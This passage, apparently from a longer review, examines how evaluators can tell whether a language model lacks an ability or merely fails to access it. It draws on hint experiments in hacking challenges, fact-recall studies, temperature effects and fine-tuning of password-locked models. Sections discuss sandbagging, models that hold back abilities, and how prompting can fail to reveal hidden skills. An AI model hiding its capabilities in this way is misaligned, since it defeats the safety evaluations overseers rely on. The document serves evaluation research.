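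Other attempts to help have lowered scores. Seah and colleagues gave two models prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or included a worked example. On one set of hacking challenges, the better model's success rate fell from 67.5 per cent to 62.0 and 62.8 per cent. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) compared prompts for GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Over two passes through a set of security challenges, the agent solved 81 with its default prompt but 68 and 75 with two prompts written for security work. All these prompts made models fail at challenges they could otherwise solve, so an evaluator should not conclude much from a prompt that doesn't help.

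Some researchers conclude that a model lacks an ability or knowledge when better prompts fail to elicit it. *Knowing How to Edit* (2025) found that better prompts did little for small models on difficult mathematics, and attributed this to the limits of the models. *Beyond Elicitation* (2025) found that three methods of prompt optimisation fixed fewer than 20 per cent of earlier failures, and argued for putting the missing knowledge into the prompt instead. Both explanations are plausible, especially for small models. But other prompts might have worked where these failed, and a model that succeeds once the knowledge is in the prompt may have had that knowledge already.

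### Hints that contain part of the solution

Hints are more ambiguous than general prompts, but they can show which part of a task a model is failing on. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Each system first received only the application's address, then also which pages had flaws, and finally the type of each flaw. The best system, GPT-5.5 with Codex, found and exploited 16.1 per cent of the flaws without hints and 33.0 per cent with more concrete hints. In a second set of tests, inside simulated company networks, its score rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent.

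The first web hint alone raised scores by as much as 22 points. Without it, the agents often never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35 per cent of flaws two steps from the starting page, but only 11 per cent of those six steps away. The hint gave the agents the result of a search they had not completed, but they still had to write the attack themselves. Their success is good evidence that they could exploit the flaws, but not that they could have found them.

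A very short hint can make a large difference. On one planning task in *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent scored 0.31 by itself, 0.62 when given the correct population data, and 0.85 when told instead that the task was a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing the most valuable set of items within a limit. The knapsack hint resembles a retrieval cue, because it is useful only to a system that already knows how to solve such problems. The population data replaced a step that the agent had got wrong. With the knapsack hint, the agent's final answer was still incorrect because it used its own faulty data.

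Some hints clearly supply what the model lacked. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task in which an agent has to produce lamps, the average rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial when a hint told the agent where to buy parts, who could wire them and what to use as stands. The model could not have learned the address of a simulated shop in training. It is less clear that the model lacked what the advice on stands gave it. Without that advice, the agent rejected folding stands because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part instead of with its budget, a mistake it may well have been able to avoid.

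The amount of information in a hint also affects how easily an attacker could do without it. Suppose one of a web application's 200 pages has a flaw. Naming the page takes 7.6 bits, and naming one of the 17 types of flaw in Liu and colleagues' tests takes up to 4.1 more. An attacker without the hint could have the model try all 3,400 combinations of page and type. For misuse, then, it may not matter whether a small hint retrieved the ability or supplied it, because attackers can get the same help by trial and error. They need to be able to see when an attack has worked, and the target has to allow many attempts. Wei and colleagues point out that a login page that locks after a few failures does not. Trial and error also could not replace a hint that contained a few hundred lines of working code.

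### The same cue for a system that lacks the ability

Clinicians can give the same sound cues to patients with semantic dementia, who have probably lost the word. If those patients could also name the picture, the cues would be supplying the answer. Most capability tests leave out this kind of comparison. To make it, an evaluator needs to give the same cue, on the same tasks, to a system known to lack the ability.

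Suppose the model that failed on 70 programs now receives a hint naming the faulty part of each one, and breaks 42 of them. The evaluator gives the same hints to a model known to be unable to write such attacks. If the second model breaks only four, the first succeeds about ten times as often with the hints, which is fairly strong evidence that it had an ability of its own. If the second model breaks 35, the ratio is only 1.2, and the hints probably supplied most of the ability.

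OpenAI ran a partial version of this control in April 2025, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models on two simulated networks. The models received the goal alone, a rough plan, or partial code for the attack. No model solved either network with the goal alone or with the plan, although the plan helped o3 and o4-mini get further. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both networks at high or fairly high rates.

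OpenAI gave the same help to older models. On the harder network, they struggled even with the code and did not always read it properly, so the code did not contain everything a model needed. On the easier network, o1 and o3-mini also succeeded with the code, which suggests that it supplied most of what they were missing there. OpenAI did not treat success with the code as a sign of high risk, which was reasonable for a model acting alone, since nobody would give it the code.

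Older models are an imperfect control because they are generally worse at following instructions and using tools, so they may fail to use a hint for reasons unrelated to attacking networks. A better control would match the tested model in everything except the ability in question. A company could train a similar model on data without the relevant material, although this is expensive and the model might work out some of what is missing. A cheaper option, modeled on the pseudowords, is to build tasks around an invented programming language or network protocol and give hints of the same kind. No model could have learned the flaws of a language that did not exist, so success would measure how far a hint and general reasoning can go by themselves.

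The evaluator should also try the hint on a password-locked model. If the hint fails to bring out the locked ability, its failure on an ordinary model is poor evidence that the ordinary model lacks the ability being tested.

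## What consistency and frequency show in a language model

The effects of a hint are hard to interpret because a hint adds information to a capability test. An evaluator can check two of the other clinical signs without helping the model, by testing whether it does worse on rare material than on common material and whether it fails on the same items each time. But the results do not mean the same thing in a model as in a patient.

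### Ten questions about each fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that models had never stored from facts they had stored but could not access. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data. One concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of another group and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

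An automated process generated ten questions for each fact. Two of them test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model must continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before the bassist's name. In the other, it receives the same opening followed by a question. These passages average 116 words.

Four more questions come without the passage. Two direct questions give the band and ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions give the bassist and ask for the band. Each pair has one question worded much like the article and one in everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

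Calderon and colleagues put these questions to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to each at temperature 1. A question's grade, *g*(*q*), is the proportion of its gradable answers that are correct. They define two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage, without thinking.
- A model *knows* a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four open questions without the passage.

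The test of encoding excludes thinking because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. The two definitions combine into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models, including the largest of Google's small open Gemma 3 models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
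| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about 26 to 34 per cent. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts. They acknowledge that reasoning from related facts could produce part of this pattern, since a model that lacks one fact about a band, for example, probably lacks others. However, most of their questions leave little to reason about.

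The passages, like any other hint, might give the answer away. The process selected facts that were hard to guess, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14 per cent of them from the same passages. That model is also a poorer reader, so it is an imperfect control, but the passages clearly do not supply most of the answers by themselves. Badly written questions could also look like failures of recall, so when four of the strongest models all failed on a question, the researchers checked the fact by hand. They removed 43 of the 237 facts they checked.

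Their conclusion that making a model larger improves storage more than recall seems too strong, because recall also improved greatly. They base it on the Gemma 3 family, in which encoding failures fell from 85 per cent in the smallest model to 23 per cent in the largest, while recall failures rose. But a model can fail to recall only what it has encoded, and the largest model had encoded more. Of the facts that each model had encoded, the smallest recalled about 6 per cent directly and the largest about 47 per cent.

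### "Some" against "all"

Knowing is defined more strictly than encoding. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others and whether or not it sees the passage. It will appear to encode 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent, of the facts and to know 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, a gap of 33 points even though the passage made no difference. The actual figures for GPT-5 are 95 and 62 per cent.

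The 90 per cent here is the chance that a question passes, not the chance that a single answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, it will get a majority of eight answers right more than 99 per cent of the time. Luck in sampling therefore explains little of such a gap, which would come mainly from some questions about a fact being harder for the model than others.

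None of the paper's robustness checks swaps "some" and "all" in the two definitions. Calderon and colleagues tried five other thresholds in place of 0.5. Even at 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly everything, so their success with the passage is well above the original threshold. But raising the threshold makes both definitions stricter without removing the difference between them. Calderon and colleagues also ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of wording and found no significant effect. Those tests compare average success, and a model can have the same average on two wordings while failing on different facts.

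Their figures for the two directions show that GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions on 74 per cent. It passed all four on about 65 per cent, so it must have passed both questions in at least one direction on about 92 per cent, or 88 per cent of all the facts. If recall in one direction were enough to count as knowing a fact, the gap between encoding and knowing would shrink from about 34 percentage points to 7.

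The main finding still holds in a weaker form. If a model can name a band's bassist but not the bassist's band, a failure researchers call the reversal curse, it has evidently stored something that connects them. On the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the connection in both directions but could not always retrieve it. That is plausible, but choosing among four options requires less than producing a name. Someone who thinks a model stores each direction separately could still call the missing direction a storage failure.

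The check changes how large the problem looks. GPT-5 recalled about a quarter of all the facts from one side only, and just 7 per cent were encoded but could not be recalled from either side.

### Rare facts in strong and weak models

Clinicians read a strong frequency effect as a sign that stored knowledge has been lost. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* adds that patients with semantic dementia keep encountering common concepts as the disease progresses, which may protect those concepts.

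Calderon and colleagues found that strong models do worse on rare facts mostly because they fail to access facts they have encoded. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. In ten of the 13 models, the gap was substantially larger for recall than for encoding.

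Judged only by its final answers, Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 40 per cent of the rare facts and 16 per cent of the popular ones. About 19 points of that 24-point difference come from facts that the model could produce when given the passage. The clinical rule would still count all the extra facts it failed on as lost or never acquired.

Popularity clearly matters for encoding as well as recall, though percentage points understate its effect on encoding because the model encoded almost all the facts. The proportion of facts it had not encoded was 11 times as high for rare facts as for popular ones, while the proportion of encoded facts it failed to recall was only 2.4 times as high. The first ratio is imprecise, since each fifth contains about 430 facts and the model failed to encode only about two of the popular ones.

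In the three smallest Gemma models, which were missing many facts, the recall gap was not substantially larger than the encoding gap. So the same sign can indicate mainly an access problem in a strong model and largely a storage problem in a weak one. An evaluator can't tell which applies without already knowing how much the model has stored.

Calderon and colleagues think that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the text from which the model learned the fact. A popular fact probably appears in training in many wordings and in both directions, so most questions about it will resemble some of the training text. A rare fact may appear in little more than its Wikipedia article, which is the text the encoding test reproduces. This explanation doesn't require stored facts to be damaged. Later practice doesn't protect common facts, because a finished model's weights stay fixed between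 conversations.

The results also fit a different account, in which the model stores rare facts more weakly. A hundred words of context may bring out a weak record when a bare question does not, much as a hint could help the patient with only five of her ten connections left. On that account, the clinicians were right that rare records are weaker, and the yes-or-no definition of encoding hides this. Either account could explain why thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Rapp and Caramazza (1993) anticipated this kind of theoretical dispute in *On the Distinction Between Deficits of Access and Deficits of Storage*.

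The method is also hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. To test encoding, the researchers had to know a text that each model had probably learned the fact from. Nobody can point to a passage that contains the skill of exploiting an unfamiliar program, and an evaluator who supplied half of a working attack would supply much of the skill.

### How temperature changes the diagnosis

A consistency test needs no source text, only a second run. The expected correlation between two runs is again φ = Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)), where *p* is each item's chance of success and *m* is the mean. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variation in a model's results into two parts, and the division shows what φ measures. For results scored right or wrong:

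*m*(1 − *m*) = Var(*p*) + mean of *p*(1 − *p*)

The total variance, on the left, is the sum of the variance between questions and the variance between attempts at the same question. φ is the proportion of the total that comes from differences between questions. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, and it plays the same role as the contingency coefficient that Warrington and Shallice used.

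Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for AI agents, running most of them 64 times on each task. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that often require tools and several steps, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where agents must find and combine information from several documents. They point out that two agents could both score 73 per cent, one with a correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30.

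By the clinical rule, a low correlation suggests an access failure and a high one suggests a storage failure. On GAIA's hardest tasks, GPT-4o with search scored 6.6 per cent with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2 per cent with a correlation of 0.63. Perhaps GPT-4o had skills it used unreliably, while GPT-5's remaining failures came from skills it lacked. But GPT-4o's score is far below the 20 per cent at which Warrington and Shallice stopped trusting their measure. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted any run longer than two minutes as a failure, so a slow website could make a result inconsistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) deals with this kind of problem by separately analysing whether a run made a genuine attempt and how well genuine attempts scored, which seems sensible for any consistency test of an agent.

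A more basic problem is that the evaluator chooses how random the model's answers are. Under greedy decoding, a fully repeatable model either always succeeds on an item or always fails, so every *p* is 0 or 1. Var(*p*) then equals *m*(1 − *m*), and φ is 1 regardless of what caused the failures.

Suppose success on each of the 100 programs depends on one choice between a right approach and a wrong one. At temperature 1, the model picks the right approach 55 per cent of the time on 30 of the programs and 40 per cent on the other 70. At temperature *T*, the odds of picking the right approach are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power 1/*T*, where *p* is the probability of picking it at temperature 1.

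| Temperature | Success rate on the 30 | Success rate on the 70 | Expected score | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 40% | 44.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 39.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 12% | 30.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 2% | 27.6 | 0.78 |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 30 | 1 |

The weights are the same in every row. At temperature 1, a clinician would diagnose an access failure, because the programs that the model fails on change almost at random from run to run. Under greedy decoding, the same 70 programs fail every time, which suggests a storage failure. Acting on that second diagnosis would be a bad mistake, because the model would break nearly all 100 programs if given ten attempts at each at temperature 1. A real attack involves thousands of tokens, so the effect of temperature would be harder to predict, but the diagnosis could change in the same way.

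Real models show similar shifts. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. At temperature 0.3, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave the same wrong answer at least nine times on 22 per cent of the questions. That share fell to 12 per cent at 0.7 and 7 per cent at 1.0, while average accuracy fell only from 64.5 to 61.6 per cent. Changing the temperature cut consistent failures by about two-thirds without adding any knowledge to the model, so consistent failure at one temperature does not establish that the knowledge is missing.

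Wang found a related shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. When he compared pairs of models, differences between questions contributed most of the noise at temperature 0.2, and differences between attempts contributed most of it at 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Larger models can be much less sensitive to temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues found that consistent errors in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 fell only from 18 to 16 per cent over the same range. *CogGym* (2026) reports that even at temperature 1, repeated answers concentrate on one response and vary far less than answers from different people.

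Training may be partly responsible for consistent wrong answers. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), the overall accuracy of two models trained to follow instructions stayed stable at temperature 1, while OLMoE-7B's became less predictable as the temperature rose. If such training concentrates a model's probabilities on one answer, a wrong answer can become very consistent without the model losing the right one. An evaluator therefore can't avoid the problem just by setting the temperature to 1.

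Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. According to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the outputs of models run on a company's servers can vary even at temperature zero, because the servers process requests in batches and some models send different tokens through different parts of the network. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent) changed between pass and fail. If 30 per cent of the tasks had passed in each run, φ would be about 0.73. This inconsistency comes from the computers that run the model, so it is not evidence that the model has a skill it uses unreliably.

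Guessing can also make a lack of knowledge look like an access failure. A model that knows nothing about the subject of a four-option test will still get about a quarter of the questions right, but on different questions each time, so its φ will be close to zero. Inconsistent success is good evidence of an ability only on tasks that a model is very unlikely to solve by chance.

### What repeated sampling can still show

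Evaluators have one large advantage over clinicians. As Wang notes, a model can make any number of independent attempts, whereas people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. If a patient still had 20 records but retrieved each only 5 per cent of the time, a clinician could not tell from two sessions. If a model succeeded on items at the same rate, 100 attempts per item would produce at least one success on more than 99 per cent of them.

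Repeated attempts also put an upper limit on the success rate. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a program, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3 per cent. This limit helps evaluators judge what an attacker with a limited number of attempts could do, but it applies only to the prompt, temperature and tools tested. A low success rate also does not show that the model lacks the ability.

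Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) show in *Thinking to Recall* that repeated sampling can miss answers a model is able to give. They asked three models factual questions from two sets, up to 100 times per question, with thinking on and with it off. They measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, nearly doubling it in one case, and the advantage often grew with more attempts. Without thinking, the models therefore failed 100 times on some questions that they could answer with it.

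Even a model's default reasoning may not reveal everything it has stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that their default reasoning does not retrieve stored knowledge as well as it could.

Consistency is more informative when the evaluator compares two conditions at the same temperature. Calderon and colleagues used it to check whether thinking helped only by making answers more varied. Variety could help a model answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, because it gives the model more chances, but it should not help the model answer correctly nearly every time. Thinking improved both measures in most of the models trained to think. The larger Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only told to reason step by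 step, answered more questions correctly at least once but did so less reliably. The Gemma results may partly reflect more varied guessing, while the results from the models trained to think are better evidence of retrieval.

Varying the temperature also helps. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) reports repeated runs on coding problems at three temperatures. On some problems, runs almost never succeeded at any temperature. On others, the success rate dropped sharply as the temperature rose, and on two it was highest at the middle temperature. If an evaluator repeats the 70 failed programs at several temperatures, any genuine success shows that the model can break that program. The model is more likely to lack the ability to break programs that fail at every temperature than those that fail only under greedy decoding, although a different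 prompt might still work.

### More time without a pause

The remaining sign, improvement when the clinician waits longer between questions, has no clear counterpart in a language model. In a new conversation, a model has the same weights and normally carries nothing over from the last question, so waiting an hour should make no difference.

An evaluator could ask about the same few items repeatedly within one conversation, as Thompson and colleagues did with patients, and see whether the answers got worse. Earlier answers might interfere with later ones, but they would stay in the prompt through any pause and disappear as soon as the text was deleted. A decline would therefore show that the model is sensitive to the contents of its prompt, not that its knowledge needs time to recover.

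Extra computation is a language model's nearest equivalent of extra time. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so length mattered as well as the switch to thinking mode. On the first set, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

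Filler differs from a clinical pause because it comes after the question and gives the model more steps to compute an answer. It could help a model work something out as well as remember it, although simple factual questions leave little to work out. As a test of access, filler has an advantage over a first letter or a Wikipedia passage because "Let me think" contains no information about the question. If a model names the right bassist only after 2,000 tokens of filler, the name can't have come from the filler. A model that still fails may have the fact stored, since filler never helped as much as real thinking did.

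## Whether fine-tuning retrieves an ability or teaches it

An evaluator who has run out of prompts, hints and extra attempts can still train the model. Suppose the model fails on 70 of the 100 programs, but breaks most of those 70 after fine-tuning on five worked attacks. Many evaluators would conclude that it already had the skill, because five examples seem too few to teach anyone to exploit software flaws. Psychologists have reasoned similarly since Hermann Ebbinghaus, who judged how much of a list he still remembered by how quickly he could relearn it.

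Concluding from successful fine-tuning that a model already had a skill assumes that the same training would not have taught the skill to a model without it. Evaluators rarely check this assumption. Greenblatt and colleagues began with the easier half of the problem, whether fine-tuning brings out a skill that the model certainly has.

### Skills behind a password

Each password-locked model was a copy of a strong model that was trained to imitate the strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the prompts paired with weak answers contained some other odd phrase, so the model had to learn the exact password.

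The researchers locked models on programming problems, mathematics, explanations of mistakes in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For programming, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password.

On the three tasks that require a long answer, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more because its answers are only choices among options, which carry little information and are easy to memorise, whereas a complete program shows the model much more about the kind of answer wanted.

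The unlocking also spread to tasks outside the training examples. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. In a model locked on both mathematics and programming, training on one unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. This spread between subjects is better evidence of retrieval than the small number of examples needed, because solutions to mathematics problems contain very little about how to write a program.

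In one check, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the model to do better, so the training seems to have weakened the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

### Where fine-tuning fails

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because eventually nobody can write examples as good as the model's best work.

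An evaluator who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successes. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never found a correct solution, so there was little to reward. In one version of the method, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds. If it succeeded once in 100 attempts, each round would contain about six successes. If it succeeded once in 100,000, it would have only a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in all 50 rounds. Fine-tuning can therefore fail to bring out a skill the model has.

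The locks may also have been unusually easy to open. In a test with very small models and simple chains of functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The larger models had also practised the hidden skill just before or during locking, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill picked up incidentally in ordinary training. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that abilities may be harder to elicit from models that hold back for their own reasons than from password-locked ones.

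Researchers have since built password-locked models whose hidden skills are harder to elicit. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one type, called a circuit-broken model. Its developers train a password-locked model further so that its internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested circuit-broken models on a coding task and found that fine-tuning brought out the hidden skill but prompting did not. A clinician who relied on the response to cues would have wrongly concluded that the skill was lost.

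### How much an example can carry

The number of examples is a crude measure, since a one-letter exam answer and a page of code each count as one. The number of training steps lacks a baseline, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* If a model recovers knowledge after 200 steps, we can't call 200 a small number, because we don't know whether a model that lacked the knowledge would have needed more.

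Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring information instead. Before each training example, the model assigns a probability *p* to the correct answer. The example then costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is small if the model expected the answer and large if it did not. Excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost of the training examples minus what the finished model would need for the same number of new ones:

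EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish by giving the right answer a 90 per cent probability, a loss of about 0.15 bits. The first reaches its final level after four examples, so its EDL is 4 × 1.85, or about 7 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Its excess loss averages half as much, about 0.92 bits, but over 1,000 examples that gives an EDL of about 920 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the second absorbed more than 100 times as much information.

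Seven bits can be enough if the training only has to tell the model which of its skills to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which a model could reasonably answer with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One training example shows the model which kind of answer to give. If the model had 16 equally likely ways to respond and the training example fitted only one, that example would remove 4 bits of uncertainty.

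When training brings out an existing skill, the EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. When training teaches a new skill, the EDL per example may rise at first. For instance, if a task depends on 50 separate concepts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all, and until then the model still lacks concepts it needs.

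The best test of this idea used models whose earlier training the researchers controlled. Donoway and colleagues report that a model needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task if they had already taught it a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. Its learning curve also changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. *Bits That Count*, the companion paper with the experiments, reports similar patterns across several model families and types of task.

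In the same experiment, a model that can multiply in one notation can't yet do so in another, but it has most of what it needs. EDL places it close to a model that already has the skill. This is sensible for estimating how easily someone could unlock the skill, but it makes the difference between a missing and a hidden ability a matter of degree.

Another way to limit the information fine-tuning can add is to limit how much of the model it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph, so they cannot contain much of a skill. Ten thousand can hold 40,000 bytes,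 which leaves more room for teaching, although training probably uses only a fraction of it.

Part of such a gap may have nothing to do with skill. A model that knows an answer but states it in the wrong form can improve greatly by learning the form, and Donoway and colleagues advise measuring EDL only on the words of the answer itself. They also acknowledge that EDL depends on the training method and doesn't show how a model improved. So there is no fixed number of bits below which training must have retrieved a skill. An evaluator has to compare the result with those from models known to have or lack the skill.

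### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger work around the missing baseline by testing a model on facts that the fine-tuning did not cover. They studied unlearning, further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Developers often judge unlearning by whether the model still answers questions correctly. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods that change a model's weights still rely on the assumption that the model's answers show what knowledge remains.

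Deeb and Roger use a stricter definition, under which unlearning has removed a fact only if nobody could tell from the weights which version of the fact the model had learned. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained on the true date would have had slightly different weights. To remove the fact, unlearning must erase that difference. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero.

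Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten and that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the training facts do not contain the test answers, any large improvement must come from information still in the weights.

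Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's test score after this retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For knowledge from ordinary training, this rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's performance on other material by no more than 5 per cent. With one method, recovery remained high even when the unlearning was strong enough to seriously damage the rest of the model.

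The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 53 per cent. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from each score leaves 28 of the original 35 points, or about 80 per cent, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

This test is more convincing than most because of its control. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, then took a model that had never seen any of them and retrained it on four-fifths of the list. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, not far above guessing. Retraining on some of the facts therefore does little to help a model that never learned the others.

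They also checked the method on knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. The model's score on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining it on some of them raised its score on the others to 83 per cent.

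The results were different when the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the normal way. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. Guessing alone would give about 25 per cent if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so those two methods may have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects would be easy to reverse. An unlearning method can therefore look effective on facts that researchers have planted but fail on facts from ordinary training. For the same reason, a lock that researchers have planted could be easier to undo than a natural failure to access an ability.

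A low recovery rate is also weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they remain. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts would not reveal the others, even though the model still stored them all.

The main difficulty for capability evaluations is that skills overlap in a way that facts need not. The evaluator could train the model on ten of the 70 failed programs and test it on the other 60. If the model then broke 45 of them, it might have recovered a hidden skill or learned techniques from the ten that also work on the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that, for this reason, their method does not cover skills such as coding. To tell which had happened, the evaluator would have to train a similar model known to lack the skill on the same ten programs, a comparison that hints also require.

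### Recovery in damaged networks

Researchers who worked with small neural networks in the 1980s were familiar with transfer to untrained items. When a network learned a set of associations and then lost some accuracy on them by learning something new, retraining it on part of the original set also improved the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987) used this effect in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They gave every connection a slow-changing weight and a fast-changing one, so that a little rehearsal could temporarily cancel the interference from later learning.

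*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) studies the same effect more generally. After a network learns two sets of associations and partly forgets both, relearning only one set often reduces its errors on the other. This happens because each association is spread across all the connections, so relearning one changes the weights that the others use.

Retraining a damaged network on one answer can partly restore another, even in a network with only two weights, *a* and *b*. Suppose both weights are 3. The answer to one question is *a* + *b*, or 6, and the answer to another is *a* + 2*b*, or 9. Damage then reduces both weights to 2, so the network answers 4 and 6. If it relearns only the second answer, by the smallest possible change in its weights, *a* becomes 2.6 and *b* becomes 3.2. The second answer is 9 again, and the first has risen from 4 to 5.8, although the network was not retrained on it.

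In this example, all the damage is to stored knowledge. The two weights hold all the network's knowledge, and there is no separate retrieval process that could have failed. After relearning, the answers are nearly right, although neither weight has returned to its original value. Relearning can make an unpractised answer worse if the damage is different, but it helps on average when the damage is random.

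If two answers are unrelated, teaching one to a network that never learned either should not improve its performance on the other. Transfer is therefore good evidence that the model once learned the answers and that some of that knowledge survived, but it can't show whether the knowledge is damaged or is intact but inaccessible.

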